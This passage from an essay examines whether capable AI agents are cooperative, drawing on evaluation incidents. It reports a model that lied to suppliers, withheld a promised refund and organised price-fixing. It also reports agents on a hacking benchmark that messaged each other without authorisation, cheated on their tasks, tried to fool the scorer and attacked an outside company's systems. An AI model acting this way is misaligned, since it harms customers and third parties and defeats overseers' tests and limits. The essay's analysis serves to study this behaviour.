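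Much of what the models do in these tests is honest trade, such as ordering stock and paying for it. But in February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, which had made more money than any model before it, had also cheated. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, lied to suppliers to get better prices, and organised its rivals into a price-fixing agreement. It had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

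By contrast, an earlier Claude model was too generous. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Staff talked it into discounts and free items, and the shop lost money. The two tests differed in too many ways to show that models become more ruthless as they become more capable. In the shop, the model was trying to please real customers, while the model in the simulation was told to maximise a score. A model that suspects its customers are simulated may also treat cheating them as a legitimate move in a game.

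Price-fixing shows why measuring cooperation by how well agents work together is misleading. Suppose two AI models run competing vending machines and sell cans that cost them $1 each. Competition keeps the price at $1.20, so they make 20 cents a can. If both agree to charge $2.50, they make $1.50 a can. Each could still win the other's customers by charging a little less, so they face a prisoner's dilemma in which keeping the agreement is the cooperative move. But customers then pay $1.30 more per can, so a model that was better at cooperating with its rivals would be worse for customers.

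These results count against the claim that a capable agent must be cooperative, at least over a simulated year. They are much weaker evidence about how common capable but uncooperative agents are, since they come from a few models whose instructions encouraged ruthlessness. They are also poor evidence about whether cheaters lose out, because a simulated customer who doesn't get her refund may have no way to sue or warn others.

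### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest example of agents cooperating with each other against outsiders came from a test of hacking ability, not cooperation. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden item of data as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, and it ran the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have so that it could see what they were capable of.

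METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later sent investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, whose only connection to the test was that it hosted material the agents hoped would help them.

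Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to use couldn't get them into the software. They started looking for a way to cheat, and within hours they could produce the correct data for any task. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the data, so most of their joint work went into finding ways to fool it. The attack grew out of this work, and METR thinks its main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked.

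By most measures the agents cooperated well. They divided up the work, shared discoveries, and developed conventions for claiming tasks and telling others to wait. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for what they called the "collective". But the cooperation was far from perfect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause and were blocking its work.

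Purely strategic agents with separate tasks wouldn't normally sacrifice themselves for each other. Some of these agents may have done so partly because they had little to lose. An agent with an impossible task couldn't succeed honestly, and some believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen the answer. But this doesn't explain everything. OpenAI describes an agent that considered helping a peer while noting that its own task wouldn't benefit, and says that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and worked for the group instead. Nearly all the activity came from copies of a single internal model, and copies that share a goal have less reason to compete. An outside observer can't easily tell whether these agents followed a norm of helping, valued each other's success, or had simply absorbed the group's goal from its messages.

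Whatever their motive, the agents helped only one another, at the expense of OpenAI, whose test they were trying to corrupt, and of Hugging Face. Several recognised this. One reasoned that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", but carried on because it might lead to a solution. Another paused because it thought it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, until a different agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Dung's distinction between knowing what is right and having a motive to do it fits most of these cases well, because the agents understood the rules well enough to describe the problem, but this usually didn't stop them.

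Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the same name that the agents seldom seemed to want to deceive people. Their efforts to hide cheating were mostly aimed at the scorer. This makes hostility towards humans an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't make the agents much safer for others. They seem to have given very little weight to Hugging Face's interests when it was in the way of something they wanted.

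The incident is better evidence about training than about capability alone. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training models to work in teams, and that training had also reinforced some kinds of cheating. Its monitors found that both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. As the model improved at its tasks, it seems to have become more cooperative towards other agents but less respectful of the limits people had set, a difference that a single measure of cooperativeness would hide.

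It is uncertain how typical this was. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share joined in, but many of the others may never have found the messages or may have had tasks they could solve. The test itself also asked agents to hack software. According to a heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, so they had to leave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

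Someone who thinks capable agents tend to be cooperative could point out that the attack gained the agents nothing. The scorer never checked how they had obtained the data, so they could have submitted their first answers and passed. Like the Foole, they broke the rules and misjudged what they would gain. But they were wrong about how the test worked, not about how others would respond to cheating, and a better-informed agent would have cheated sooner and with less effort. The agents did lose out in the end. Six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, OpenAI stopped the runs and locked away the main model, which was possible because people could still switch the agents off.
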